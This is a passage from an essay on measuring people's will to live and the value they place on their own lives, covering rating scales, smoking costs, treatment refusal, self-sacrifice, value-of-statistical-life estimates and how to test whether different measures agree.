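In both studies the ratings varied with symptoms such as breathlessness, anxiety and depression. If a patient marks 80 in the morning and 30 at night, when she is struggling to breathe, she may have stopped wanting to live, or she may want to live as much as ever, but not like this. Bornet, Bernard and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Will to Live* that someone can wish to live and wish to die at the same time, and that saying you want to die can be a cry for help. A patient can't give such an answer on a single line from no will to live to complete will to live.

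Bornet and colleagues found 25 instruments for measuring the will to live, 15 of which consist of one question. None had been shown to agree with an accepted standard, and four in five of the articles that introduced an instrument cited none of the others. The average score was high, 7.6 out of 10, and slightly higher among patients in palliative and cancer care. As expected, scores were lower among people with suicidal intent (a correlation of −0.76 in one of the clearest results). This is good evidence that the questions capture something about wanting to live, but little evidence of what a score of 6 means compared with an 8.

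### When people don't preserve themselves

Smoking looks like strong evidence of a weak wish to live. Sarah Jackson, Martin Jarvis and Robert West (2024) estimated in *The price of a cigarette* that each cigarette shortens a smoker's life by about 20 minutes, so a pack of 20 shortens it by nearly seven hours. If a year of life is worth $611,000, those hours are worth about $465. For a 40-year-old who would lose them four decades from now and discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, the loss is still worth about $140 today, which is more than most smokers would pay for a pack.

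A smoker may value his later years far less than HHS assumes, underestimate the harm, or be addicted. About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, which suggests addiction in many cases. In *Cigarette Smokers as Job Risk Takers*, Kip Viscusi and Joni Hersch (2001) found that smokers take jobs with a higher risk of injury than non-smokers do, but receive less extra pay for the risk. That suggests smokers are more tolerant of danger in general. But smokers also have more accidents in the same jobs, so they may be paid less because employers offer them less, not because they mind the danger less.

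Refusing treatment is often easier to interpret, because a doctor can ask why and offer an alternative. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions but accept surgery that avoids them. They evidently want to live, but their religious commitment outweighs that wish when the two conflict. A patient who refuses an operation because she wrongly believes it always fails should change her mind when she learns the facts. Other patients have lost some of their wish to live, sometimes out of concern for other people. Psychiatric News' *Psychological Factors Outweigh Physical in Patients' Will to Live* (2005) reports a study by Chochinov in which the main factors were hopelessness, loss of dignity and distress at burdening others. If a patient accepts treatment once her daughter has help at home, she had refused mostly out of concern for her daughter.

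Self-sacrifice is the weakest evidence of how much someone values her own life. Suppose a mother runs into a burning house, which raises her child's chance of survival from 20 to 90 per cent but gives her a 30 per cent chance of dying. The expected gain is 0.7 of her child's life, and the expected loss is 0.3 of her own. Even a mother who valued her own life twice as highly as her child's would go in, since 0.7 is more than 2 × 0.3. Her choice only puts an upper limit on how much she values her life relative to her child's, and she may still demand a lot of money to do a dangerous job such as roofing.

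### What agreement would show

The evidence firmly supports the conclusion that most people will give up something, but not everything, to reduce their risk of death. They buy smoke alarms, but they also accept the risk of driving to restaurants. In rich countries, average and official values of a statistical life mostly run from about $3 million to $14 million, though the true averages may be below $2 million if the corrections for publication bias are right. Which figure an agency should use depends on whose willingness to pay counts, how to discount later years and which studies to trust.

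All these instruments except the direct questions measure self-preservation against something else. Wages compare it with money, the standard gamble with health, and the mother's choice with her child's life. A person can be reluctant to risk death for money but willing to risk it for health without contradicting herself. So if two instruments disagree, one may be inaccurate, or both may be correctly measuring different trades.

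Even if a wage study and a survey agreed on average, they could still disagree about every worker, just as the AI model matched the overall total but reversed two groups' opinions. Most of the studies that the OECD combined measured different people by different methods, so they can't rule this out.

A better test would give the same people several measures. If those who demanded the most pay for danger also required the best odds in the standard gamble and reported the strongest will to live, the three results would probably have a common cause. Researchers would need to compare people with similar incomes and beliefs about the risks, since differences in either could make the results agree for reasons unrelated to wanting to live. They could also check whether the measures change together. If relieving a patient's breathlessness raised her reported will to live but left her just as willing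 to gamble on a dangerous cure, the rating and the gamble would measure different things.
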